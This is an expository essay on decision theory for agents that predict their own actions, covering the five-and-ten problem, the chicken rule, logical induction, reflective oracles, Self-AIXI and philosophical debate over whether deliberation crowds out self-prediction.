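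Nesov also tried to extend the rule to other agents' decisions. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent is powerful enough to simulate a weak predictor. The agent can then find out what is in the large box and has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, so the predictor has to expect it to take both boxes, and the agent loses the million. Nesov proposed that the agent should take both boxes if it proves, within M steps, that the predictor expects it to take only one. This would keep the agent from learning the prediction too early and might make the agent simple enough for the predictor to understand. He left a proof that this works as an open problem. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way. Nesov replied that it might be best to treat all sorts of facts this way, if the agent could still predict them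 given its own choice.

### The only search order that always works

Benson-Tilsen proved that, for one class of agents, the chicken rule is the only repair that guarantees the best result. These agents don't contain an explicit chicken rule. They have a halting oracle and know the order in which they try amounts for each action, as in the derivation above.

For any action, such an agent records either the true amount or the first amount it tried. If it records a false amount, it must be able to prove both that amount and the true one for the same action. The two amounts contradict each other, so it can prove that it won't take the action. From that it can prove any amount, including the first one it tried, so that is the one it records.

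The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true amounts and the first amounts it tries. When there are two actions, ignoring ties, it takes the worse one if two conditions hold. The true amount for the worse action must be higher than the first amount the agent tries for the better action, and so must the first amount it tries for the worse action. The two bills give these results:

| First amount tried for the $5 bill | First amount tried for the $10 bill | Bill the agent takes |
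|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $5 |
| $100 | $3 | $5 |
| $5 | $10 | $10 |
| Infinite | Infinite | $10 |

In the first row, the $5 bill is worth $5, and that is also the first amount the agent tries for it. The agent first tries $0 for the $10 bill, which is lower, so it takes the $5. The third row works because the first amount the agent tries for the $10 bill happens to be right. A designer who doesn't know the payoffs in advance can't rely on this.

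Starting with a high but finite amount isn't safe either. Suppose the agent tries $100 first for two actions worth $150 and $200, and its rule for ties favors the $150 action. If it found a proof that it won't take the $200 action, it would record $100 for that action. It would record either $100 or $150 for the other action and take it either way. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the agent takes the $150 action.

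If the agent tries an infinite amount first for every action, a proof that it won't take an action would let it prove that the action is worth an infinite amount. The agent would then take that action, and its proof system would be unsound because no action is worth an infinite amount. So a sound system never proves that the agent won't take an action, and the agent records only true amounts. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. If the designer knows the highest amount that any action could yield, the agent can start with that instead of infinity. Benson-Tilsen proved that no other choice of first amounts guarantees the best result for every possible set of payoffs.

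The result applies only to a narrow class of agents, which includes no real AI system. These agents reason only by deduction, choose among a finite number of actions, act once, and can find out whether any given statement has a proof. Their outcome depends only on their action, and they can prove what each action leads to. They also know the order in which they search for proofs. The derivation needs this because the existence of a proof doesn't by itself show that the agent will find that proof first.

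Even within these worlds, an agent of a different design could avoid the problem. Because the payoff depends only on the action, the agent could work out what *any* program would get by returning that action. Benson-Tilsen notes that this would give the right payoffs, but he doesn't use it because he wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by logical deduction, which requires reasoning about what their own program returns. His result therefore supports keeping agents ignorant of their own choices only if they evaluate their options by proving things about themselves.

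### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen defends the rule but calls it unappealing, and writes that an agent using it seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". One reply is that the agent loses only one kind of fact, and only for a time. Nesov's agent searches for M steps before it chooses, and once it has chosen, nothing prevents it from proving what it did. But the rule prevents more than it needs to. The agent in the five-and-ten problem went wrong because it used a proof about its own choice to work out what the *other* choice would bring. The same proof would have done no harm if the agent had kept it out of that calculation. The rule stops the agent from finding the proof at all because nobody had a precise way to say which uses of it are legitimate.

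An agent that can rewrite its own program might delete the chicken rule, though Benson-Tilsen says it isn't clear whether it would. Demski's *Understanding Trust* investigates the general question of whether an agent's design will "tile", or carry over when the agent modifies itself. The chicken rule never fires, so an agent might remove it as useless code. But the agent can't prove within its own system that the rule never fires, because that would amount to proving that the system is consistent. It might also be able to prove that without the rule it would sometimes take $5 instead of $10, which would be a good reason to keep the rule. Neither point guarantees that the agent would keep it.

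A deeper objection is that when the agent considers an option it won't take, it imagines a situation in which its own logic has failed. Suppose it takes the $10. Its comparison favored the $10, so it could have taken the $5 only if the chicken rule had fired, and the rule fires only if the proof system has proved something false. This usually does no harm, because the $5 bill is worth $5 whether or not the logic works, but it can matter if what the agent receives depends on the logic itself.

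*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world of this kind. Option 1 pays $10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and $0 if it isn't, while option 2 always pays $5. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, option 1 is better. The agent takes option 1 if it can prove that option 1 would pay $10, and otherwise takes option 2.

The agent takes option 2. Suppose it had a proof that option 1 would bring $10. Arithmetic could then prove that this proof exists, and so that the agent takes option 1 and gets $10. But the agent gets $10 from option 1 only if arithmetic is consistent, so arithmetic would have proved its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. The agent would therefore take option 1 only if arithmetic were inconsistent, in which case option 1 would pay nothing. This reasoning proves that if the agent takes option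 1, it gets $0. Intuitively, though, taking option 1 wouldn't make arithmetic inconsistent, and the agent would get $10.

The example also counts against using proof length to detect spurious counterfactuals. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggested treating "if P, then Q" as spurious when the shortest way to prove it is to prove that P is false, or that Q is true regardless. Slepnev answered that someone could tamper with the proof system to make some proofs longer than others. The counterexample targets a related conjecture by Garrabrant, and its author argues that we should trust our intuition that the $0 isn't a real consequence of taking option 1.

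### Searching from the best outcome down

Later versions no longer need a separate chicken rule. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. It searches for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome, then for a proof that some action leads to the second best, and so on. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

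In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, the outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent would get 3 only by defecting while its copy cooperated, which can't happen, so it finds no proof for 3. It then proves that cooperating brings 2 and cooperates. The order of the search serves the same purpose as the chicken rule. If the agent could prove that it wouldn't take some action, it could also prove that this action led to the best outcome, so it would take either that action or another that it had proved led to the best outcome. If it took the action it had proved it wouldn't take, its proof system would be unsound. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or there is no action it can prove it won't take.

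This makes the case for ignorance weaker than it first appeared. Such an agent needs to be ignorant of its choice only when it can't get the best possible outcome. If it is going to get that outcome anyway, it may be able to foresee its choice, because the knowledge can't lead it to anything worse.

Researchers also studied these agents in a simplified form called modal UDT, which uses the logic of what is provable. An earlier proof that such agents choose optimally needed special axioms for each problem. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* replaces those axioms with a strong enough assumption that arithmetic is consistent. The result should hold both for agents with the chicken rule and for agents that search from the best outcome down.

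The protection disappears when the agent reasons about a different program. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always chooses Low, which is worth 1, although Medium is worth 2 and High is worth 3. If someone asks the proof-searching procedure for that program's best action, the procedure starts with the best outcome, 3, and may consider Medium before High. Since the program provably never chooses Medium, there is a proof that "if it chose Medium, it would get 3", so the procedure recommends Medium. When the agent evaluated itself, a proof that it wouldn't take an action could change what it did, but the other program chooses Low whatever anyone proves about it.

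Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a satisfactory theory would have to explain "counterpossibles", statements about what would follow if something logically impossible were true. They aren't sure that such a general theory exists. Like Benson-Tilsen, they hope the study of logical uncertainty will bring progress. Under logical uncertainty, a reasoner can know a program's entire text and still be unsure what it will return. An agent that reasons this way would give each of its possible choices a probability instead of trying to prove which one it will make.

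## Agents that assign probabilities to their own actions

A proof-searching agent either proves that it will take an action or fails to, but an agent that reasons in probabilities can also think it 70% or 99% likely that it will take the $10 bill. An option-credence is the probability an agent assigns to taking an option while it is still deciding. Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent should have option-credences, but designers have built several theories of choice around agents that do. The chicken rule exists because certainty about a choice can make an agent choose badly. If near-certainty doesn't have this effect, a designer may not have to hide anything from the agent.

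### When the forecast reaches zero

Many designs score an action by working out what is likely to happen given that the agent takes it. Probability theory does this by division:

P(X given A) = P(X and A) / P(A)

Suppose the agent thinks it 1% likely that it will take the $10 bill, and also 1% likely that it will take the bill and get $10. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 1, so the agent is sure that taking the bill would bring $10, and takes it. The division would also work if both probabilities were one in a million. But if the agent is certain that it won't take the bill, both probabilities are zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. If the designer's code then values taking the $10 bill at $0, the agent takes the $5 bill, as in the five-and-ten problem, and its prediction that it wouldn't take the $10 bill turns out to be correct.

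*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", meaning the agent must give every possible history and action a probability above zero. Including one hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement. Suppose an agent gives 99% probability to the hypothesis that it always takes the $5, and 1% to the hypothesis that it tosses a coin. After it has taken the $5 ten times, the probability of the coin hypothesis has fallen to about one in 100,000, and the chance that the agent takes the $10 next time is about one in 200,000. Each further time it takes the $5, that chance roughly halves, but it never reaches zero.

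This gives the $10 bill a defined expected value, but that value may be wrong. Suppose the agent assigns 99% probability to taking the $5 and the $10 bill being genuine, and 1% to taking the $10 and the bill being forged. Given that it takes the $10, the agent is certain the bill is forged, so it expects to gain nothing by taking it. It therefore takes the $5 and never learns that the $10 bill was genuine.

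The agent made this mistake by treating its own choice as evidence about the bill. Otherwise, it would have valued the $10 bill at 99% of $10, or $9.90, and taken it. In *Universal AI as Imitation*, Ortega rules this out by treating actions as interventions, so that the agent updates its beliefs only on how the world responds. His agent chooses by sampling from its forecast of its own actions, so if it forecasts an action at 70%, it takes that action with probability 70%. It can know these odds exactly, but it doesn't know its choice until it draws the sample.

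### Exploration and its costs

The usual remedy for untested beliefs is exploration, in which the agent on rare occasions takes an action it does not think best. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a common version, in which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability τ and otherwise takes the one it thinks best. If there are n actions, the one it thinks best has probability 1 − τ + τ/n, and each of the others has probability τ/n.

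With two bills and τ = 0.02, the agent takes the bill it prefers 99% of the time. If it wrongly believes that the $10 bill is worthless, it will still take that bill about once in 100 rounds, and can then correct its belief. After that, it takes the $5 bill by accident in 1% of rounds, which lowers its average from $10 to $9.95. No action has probability zero, but the agent can still predict its own choice with 99% accuracy, because the only part of the choice it doesn't know in advance is a random number.

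Exploring costs only five cents here, but the cost depends on the worst action available. If one of the two actions costs $10,000, exploring it 1% of the time costs $100 a round on average. A designer can make the agent explore less, and Kim and Lee's proof requires a limit of this kind. For an agent that values each step's reward 10% less than the one before and has to end up within 0.1 of the best possible value on a scale from 0 to 1, τ must be at most 0.001. An agent that explores less also takes longer to discover its mistakes.

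Exploring less doesn't protect an agent if a single mistake can be fatal. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) point out in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* that agents which meet certain strict standards of eventual optimality also die with certainty. An agent has to keep trying actions to be sure of finding the best behavior in every environment, including actions that lead into any trap the environment contains.

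Exploration can also mislead the agent, because a random action may not have the same results as a deliberate one. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor might be able to foresee the agent's deliberate choices but not the random numbers that make it explore.

| What the agent does deliberately | Contents of the large box | Result of the deliberate choice | Result when it explores the other choice |
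|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes | Nothing | $1,000 | $0 |
| Takes only the large box | $1 million | $1 million | $1,001,000 |

In both rows, the agent's records show that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. An agent that starts by taking only the large box will therefore learn to take both, and its winnings will fall from $1 million to $1,000. The records accurately show what happens when the agent departs from its policy by accident, but the agent needed to know what would happen if it had a different policy.

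### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

These examples don't explain where the agent's forecasts come from. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Under that assumption, an agent that knows its own source code would be certain of its choice from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that doesn't need this assumption. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about the output of a long calculation or about its own probabilities, and improves these probabilities over time.

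The method resembles a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The algorithm sets prices so that no reasonably fast trading strategy with limited possible losses can make unlimited profits. Suppose 70% of a long series of slow programs print 1, in no pattern that a fast strategy can detect. If the price of "this program prints 1" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy every share and gain an average of 20 cents on each, so its total profit would grow without limit. The price therefore has to approach 70 cents, long before anyone has finished running the programs.

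Paying out bets only on proof would give the wrong prices for statements that nobody can prove or refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how the method avoids this. The method values a trader's shares in every "world" (an assignment of true or false to each statement) that is consistent with basic logic and with what a theorem prover has proved so far. A statement and its negation therefore have probabilities that add up to 1, even if neither is ever proved.

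An agent could use such a market to forecast its own choice. If Lloyd's choice at Josie's were the output of a slow program, the market could price a bet on the chile rellenos at 95 cents based on his previous orders, without working through his deliberation.

The market also has to price statements that depend on their own price. Suppose there is one statement for each day, which is true if its own probability that day is below 80% and false otherwise. At a price of 70 cents, the statement would be true, and buyers would gain 30 cents a share. At 90 cents, it would be false, and sellers would keep the whole 90 cents. Buyers and sellers could profit in this way until the price came close to 80 cents.

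*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) illustrates the result with a brain scanner that calls a claim true if your confidence in it is below 80%. Your confidence should move back and forth so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will call the claim true, though you think it about 80% likely that it will. This resembles how the forecaster randomised between 49% and 51% against the contrary box.

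A designer could use this effect to make an agent explore. Suppose the agent takes some unattractive action exactly when the market assigns a probability below 1% to its doing so. The statement "I take this action" is then true only if its own probability is low, so that probability should settle near 1%, and the agent should take the action about 1% of the time. This rule works like the chicken rule, except that the agent acts in response to a low probability instead of a proof that it won't take the action.

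Without a rule like this, logical induction doesn't solve the problem of untested options. If an agent never takes the $10 bill, the probability it assigns to "I take the $10" falls towards zero. A trader with absurd views about what the bill would bring then risks almost nothing by betting on them, so the market cannot correct those views.

### An oracle that tosses a coin

Logical induction handles contrary statements by approximation. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives a way to answer questions about contrary programs exactly. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" The program may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

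Meulemans and colleagues give the example of a program that checks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half. It outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no", so any definite answer would be wrong, as with the red and green box.

If the oracle instead answers "yes" with probability s, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − s. When s is 0.3, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7, which is more than one half, so the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time, not 30% of the time. The only consistent value is s = 0.5, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the oracle may answer at random. If the threshold in the program's question were 0.8 instead of one half, the oracle would have to answer "yes" 20% of the time.

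Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects. No computer can implement one, but Meulemans and colleagues cite a 2016 proof that a program can approximate the answers of some reflective oracles ever more closely, though it can never compute how close it is. Reflective oracles need randomness because, according to Kusum (2026) in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, no deterministic oracle can overcome the obstacle that they do.

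An agent with a reflective oracle can learn the exact probability of each of its own actions before it acts. If one action is clearly best, that probability can be 100%. The only information the agent can't get from the oracle is the result of a coin toss, which the oracle uses only when no definite answer would be consistent. Knowing the probability needn't cause a division by zero, because the agents that Fallenstein and colleagues define use causal decision theory, which compares the effects of each action without treating the choice as evidence of anything else.

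Some agents have more than one consistent forecast. For the Nora who does whatever is forecast, "you will go" and "you will stay" are both fixed points, so a predictor that announces one of them determines where she spends the evening. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) treats this as a safety problem for AI systems that are meant only to predict, since picking one self-fulfilling answer over another is a kind of action. It proposes answering with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The set is never empty, and it contains only one number when the answer doesn't affect the outcome.

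### Predicting later moves in order to choose the next one

Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI, an agent that depends on self-prediction. It is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and searches through all its possible future actions for the best plan. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers use it as a standard for an ideal agent.

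Self-AIXI replaces most of this search with forecasts of its own behavior. It has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another, its self-model, about its own policy, the rule that determines its actions. It updates the self-model from the actions it takes. To score an action, it assumes that it takes that action now and afterwards behaves as the self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest score. As the self-model learns from these choices, it comes to predict an agent that keeps improving its choices in this way.

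Practical systems already make similar predictions about their own actions. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, searches ahead for good moves and trains a neural network to predict which moves the search will favor. Catt and colleagues compared simple approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

The self-model also forecasts the agent's next action, and under the assumptions of the theory that forecast becomes accurate. This does no harm because the agent doesn't use the forecast to score its options. It puts each action into the calculation in turn, much as McCarthy replaced a machine part's output with signals of his choice. It also doesn't divide by the action's probability, because its model of the environment takes the action as an input. Catt and colleagues remark that, with the widest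 class of policies, the self-model can represent the agent's whole method of evaluating and improving its choices, so forecasting isn't a way to avoid that computation.

"Self-Predictive Universal AI" proves that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's over time. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses about its environment include the true one, and that its hypotheses about itself include its actual policy. It also assumes that the agent is "sensible off-policy", a condition the paper conjectures will hold except in exotic cases. Roughly, the behavior the self-model predicts must not fall much further short of ideal after an action the agent avoids than after one it takes.

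An agent that assigns probabilities to its own actions can choose badly because it underestimates how well it will choose later. Suppose an agent can turn right and get $5, or turn left into a room where it can take either $1 or $8. It has never been in the room, and its self-model gives each choice there a probability of one half. It therefore values turning left at $4.50 and turns right. It would certainly take the $8 if it were in the room, but it never goes in, so it never learns this about itself.

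Exploration solves this case. Suppose the self-model predicts by counting past choices, starting with one imaginary choice of each kind. After the agent turns left once by accident and takes the $8, its predicted probability of taking the $8 again rises to two thirds. The expected value of turning left is now about $5.67, so the agent starts going left on purpose. Planning one more step ahead would also work, because the agent would then compare the $1 and the $8 directly instead of relying on its self-model.

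Meulemans and colleagues later reported that the third assumption fails for the very broad, simplicity-weighted hypotheses that AIXI uses. Kim and Lee call the assumptions of the original proof unjustified and add random exploration to Self-AIXI. They prove that this version ends up close to optimal, within a margin that depends on the exploration rate, without assuming that it is sensible off-policy.

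They still need the other assumptions, which reflective oracles can satisfy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies these oracles to Self-AIXI and suggests that Self-AIXI also describes human planning, since we plan our future actions without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

### An agent inside its own model

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues instead have a single set of hypotheses about "universes", each containing the agent and its environment. The agents predict their own actions and observations together, so an action can be evidence about the world.

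Treating one's own choice as evidence caused the mistake about the forged bill, but it can also help. Suppose an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the agent assigns probability q to the other player making the same move, it expects 2q from cooperating and 3 − 2q from defecting. Cooperating is better if q is greater than 75%. An agent that does not treat its choice as evidence about the other player's move will defect, even against an exact copy.

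Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent assigns positive probability to the true universe, which contains the agent itself, its predictions become as good as if it knew that universe, including predictions of its own actions. They also construct hypotheses that meet this condition, using either reflective oracles or a similar device of their own. With their device, agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

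In the version that plans without limit, the agent ignores its self-model when it chooses. It can therefore become almost certain of what it will do and still compare all its options. This is strong evidence that an agent does not need to be ignorant of its choice, at least if it is an idealised agent with an uncomputable oracle.

The paper also describes a simple case with no randomness, in which such an agent's action rules out every universe where it does something else. The agent looks for the action that leaves it in the most rewarding remaining universe, and so acts as if it were deciding which universe it lives in, though that universe may have been fixed from the start. This is close to apparent free will, but the impression of deciding comes from how the agent calculates, not from ignorance of its likely choice.

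Accurate predictions don't guarantee good choices, however. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any set of deterministic policies, even bad ones, the agents can hold beliefs that make their own policies seem best and that their experience never contradicts. For example, an agent may believe that any departure from its routine would be a catastrophe. It predicts its routine perfectly, never departs from it and so never learns that the belief is false. Curiosity about valuable information may not be enough to overcome such a belief, so the researchers recommend more active exploration.

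### Trusting whatever keeps its promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) approach the problem through rewards instead of predicted actions. Like logical induction, their theory doesn't assume that an agent knows all the consequences of what it knows. A rational agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis about rewards infinitely often and follow those that lead to the high rewards they predict.

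For the two bills, one hypothesis might recommend taking the $10 bill and predict a payoff of $10, while another recommends the $5 bill and predicts $5. Both predictions prove accurate when the agent tests them, so it follows the hypothesis with the higher payoff. A false claim that the $10 bill is worthless can't keep the agent from ever taking the bill and finding out, because the agent has to keep testing the hypothesis that recommends it.

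An agent can test a hypothesis infinitely often without testing it frequently. If it tests in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it will have run only six tests by round 100,000, so the average loss per round from testing can approach zero. But it can't safely test a fatal action even once. For agents that interact repeatedly, Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, a result about which strategies the agents can settle into.

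### What a designer still has to add

Agents that assign probabilities to their own actions don't generally need to be prevented from predicting them. A forecast of 99% does no harm by itself, and even certainty is harmless if the agent can work out an action's consequences without using the probability that it will take that action. A designer can arrange this by making each action an input to the calculation. If the agent conditions on its action instead, the designer must keep every action's probability above zero. Agents that use reflective oracles must also be able to break ties at random, because sometimes no definite forecast of their choice would be consistent.

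Planning further ahead can correct an agent's mistaken view of its own later choices, but not a mistaken view of the world. To learn what an untried action would do, the agent needs exploration or information from elsewhere, and another agent's experience can mislead it too. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each action instead of modeling its environment. They prove that AIQI may never come close to the best behavior if it learns from another agent's record, because the rewards in that record depend on how the other agent acted afterward. For example, a self-driving car that learned this way from a driver who always panicked on highways would rate highways as dangerous and keep to side streets.

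## A person who is already sure what they will decide

An idealised artificial agent can be almost certain of its next action and still compare its options properly. Some philosophers think a person who is really choosing can't, or shouldn't, forecast their choice in this way. Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, gave their thesis its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction".

The thesis resembles Immanuel Kant's idea that we can see an action either as an event with natural causes or from the perspective of freedom. Most of its defenders apply it only to the choice a person is making now, according to Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). A friend can predict that you will order red wine tonight, and you can predict your own order for next week. But if the thesis is right, you have no forecast of which you will pick while you are weighing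 red against white, for reasons unrelated to how hard the choice is to calculate.

### Impossible, irrational or useless

Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. According to the weak thesis, a person who is choosing gives no option a probability of 0 or 1, so they can't be certain what they will do. According to the strong thesis, they give the options no probabilities at all, which also rules out being 70% sure of ordering the red.

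Defenders of the strong thesis disagree about what is wrong with option-credences. In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn wrote that probably anyone would find it absurd to attribute to people probabilities for things they control, which suggests that these credences don't exist. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, takes the thesis to mean that option-credences are irrational, and counts Levi, Itzhak Gilboa and Huw Price among its defenders. Price argues that people who are choosing have no evidence, from their own point of view, about how they will choose.

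In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) says that Rabinowicz has misdescribed his position. Levi accepts that someone could have credences about which option they will choose and still be coherent. He calls these credences a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that has no effect on the decision, and insists only that a chooser can't use them to calculate what the options are worth.

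He also corrects the weak thesis. Someone choosing between red and white wine can be certain of ordering one or the other. And a probability of 0 doesn't always mean that something is impossible. If someone tossed a fair coin forever, the probability that the share of heads failed to settle at one half would be 0, but it could still happen. Levi requires only that every option remain a serious possibility, that is, compatible with everything the chooser fully believes.

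If option-credences are impossible, no agent that deliberates can have them. If they are irrational, a designer should build the agent to avoid them. If they are only useless, the agent can have them safely as long as it doesn't use them to value its options.

### Betting on your own choice

Philosophers and economists often measure your credence in a statement by the most you would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true. Share prices in logical induction work in much the same way. Spohn and Levi both argue that this measure fails when you bet on your own choice.

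Suppose that doing A is worth $10 to you and doing B is worth $8. Before you choose, someone offers you one of these tickets:

| Ticket | Total if you buy it and do A | Total if you buy it and do B | Your best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs $0.95, pays $1 if you do A | $10.05 | $7.05 | Buy it and do A |
| Costs $1, pays $5 if you do B | $9 | $12 | Buy it and do B |
| Costs $0.20, pays $1 if you do B | $9.80 | $8.80 | Refuse it and do A |
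| Costs $20, pays $25 if you do B | −$10 | $13 | Buy it and do B |

The ticket on A is worth buying at any price below $1, because you can make it pay by doing what you already wanted to do. By the usual measure, you are therefore certain that you will do A. But a ticket on B changes what you should do if its net gain is more than $2, the amount by which you prefer A to B. Paying $1 for a ticket that pays $5 is worthwhile, while paying 20 cents for one that pays $1 isn't, although the odds are the same. Paying $20 for a ticket that pays $25 is worthwhile at much worse odds. So the prices you would pay show how much you prefer one option to the other, not how likely you think you are to choose it.

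Levi uses the ticket on A to argue for the strong thesis. If its price did reveal your credence, you would be certain of doing A. B would then no longer be a serious possibility for you, so by the weak thesis it wouldn't be one of your options. The same would happen in every choice. Only the best options would ever be available, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. To avoid this result, Levi denies that a chooser should have credences of this kind.

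Rabinowicz replies that you might not follow through. If you think there is a 10% chance that you will weaken and do B, a ticket paying $1 if you do A is worth only 90 cents on average, so you shouldn't pay 95 cents for it. He compares this with a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle who is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Similarly, you can be willing to buy the ticket *and* do A without being willing to buy the ticket whatever you then do.

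Levi answers that a chooser who has been offered the ticket has four options, such as "buy it and do A", and believes they can carry out whichever they choose. Someone who doubts whether A will follow is only predicting, not choosing between A and B. This answer defends the calculation in the table, but it doesn't show that choosers lack option-credences. You can be sure you will carry out whichever plan you choose and still be unsure which plan that will be.

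Hájek and Rabinowicz both conclude that bets are sometimes a bad way to measure credences. For example, Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he held a ticket that paid him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would probably lie awake worrying about it. It would change his chance of sleeping, but he had a credence before anyone offered him the ticket. The philosopher James Joyce made a similar reply to Levi in 2002, arguing that option-credences are hard to measure but not incoherent.

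Rabinowicz also describes a bet that could in principle measure these credences. You agree on a price for a ticket that pays $1 if you do A, and the other party then decides whether you have to buy or sell it. Suppose your credence in doing A is 70%. At a price of 60 cents, you would gain 10 cents on average by buying but lose 10 cents by selling. At 80 cents, the reverse would be true. If you have no idea which side you will be on, and judge the deal by its worse side, you will accept only a price of 70 cents. The deal gives you no reason to favor A or B, because you don't know which would pay. Rabinowicz admits that this would rarely work in practice, since any hint about which side you will be on would give you a motive to favor one option. But the bet connects option-credences to betting, which Spohn and Levi thought impossible.

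### What these credences could be for

Levi's argument also assumes that a rational chooser is certain to take the best option. Hájek points out that a rational person can doubt their own rationality. Even someone who is sure of choosing the best option may not yet know which one it is, and may be deliberating to find out. An ideal reasoner might see the answer immediately, but then it would not be deliberating, so deliberation could not crowd out prediction. This reply is strong for a bounded agent, which needs time to compare its options and can keep them all open while it does.

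Hájek adds that you can be certain you will order the red and still be able to order the white, a point similar to McCarthy's "I can, but I won't".

Spohn argues more simply that people choose the option they like most, however probable it is, so their credences about what they will choose play no part in the choice. Rabinowicz answers that these credences can be useless without being harmful. If you thought this morning, because of your past orders, that you were 80% likely to have the red tonight, your evidence hasn't changed when you open the menu, so anyone who wants you to give up the estimate needs to say what harm it does.

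He also suggests two uses for option-credences. They might let you spend less time on an option that looks unattractive and that you probably won't choose, and they can explain why some decisions are unstable. In a standard example, a man can flee from Death to either of two cities, and Death is waiting in the one it predicted he would choose. The more he leans toward one city, the more likely he thinks it is that Death is there, and the safer the other city looks.

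According to Hájek, the philosopher Brian Skyrms turned this kind of feedback into a theory of deliberation. An agent starts with a credence for each option, uses these credences to calculate each option's value, raises its credence in the options that look better than its current mix of options, and repeats. For the man fleeing Death, the process can settle at 50% for each city, where neither looks safer. In this theory, deliberating largely consists of revising these credences, so an agent without them couldn't deliberate.

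Giving up option-credences also means giving up other beliefs. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq. His wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he thinks it 30% likely that she will worry, he must also think it 30% likely that he will choose Iraq. So under the strong thesis he can't have a credence about whether she will worry until he has decided.

Rabinowicz shows that even beliefs about evidence can fix an option-credence. Suppose you face the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Whichever choice you make, you think it 90% likely that the predictor expected it, and whichever choice the predictor expects, you think it 90% likely that you will make it. Let a be the probability that you take only the large box, and b the probability that the predictor expects this. Then:

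a = 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b)

b = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a)

The only solution is that a and b are both one half, so you have an option-credence even if you didn't want one. Levi accepts that this happens and concludes that Newcomb's problem, as philosophers usually set it up, isn't a proper decision problem. That is a serious drawback of the thesis, because someone standing in front of the boxes would still have to choose.

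### Deciding instead of predicting

Hájek finds it strange that your credences should vanish when you start to deliberate and return when you finish. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) reply that such gaps are common. In their example, the detective Miss Marple is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something new, and she spends the afternoon working out what it implies. During that time, it would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident, but she hasn't reached a new figure yet. Liu and Price think deliberation is a similar process of updating, except that it concerns what you will do.

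This makes the gaps less worrying, but it doesn't show that every chooser must have them. Miss Marple could remember her old figure, and if she thought faster the gap would be shorter. Liu and Price accept this and look for a deeper reason in the work of the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally answer by considering the weather, not by examining your mind. Philosophers call this transparency. Moran thinks that questions about what you are going to do now work the same way, so you answer them by considering what would be good to do.

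Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks the guest whether he will have toast today, and then whether he *expects* to order it. He can answer the first question only by making up his mind. To answer the second, he is supposed to consider himself as an outsider would, but while he is still deciding, trying to do so just brings him back to the first. On this view, deciding takes the place of predicting because it answers the same question in a different way.

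The guest's phone might be able to predict his order from his previous breakfasts. Liu and Price don't count the phone as part of the agent, because it doesn't share responsibility for the decision. They allow that someone could call the guest and the phone together an "extended agent", and that the thesis would be false of it. But the guest could look at the phone and believe its prediction before he has decided. Transparency explains why he can't decide by reading the phone, but not why he would have to stop believing what he read.

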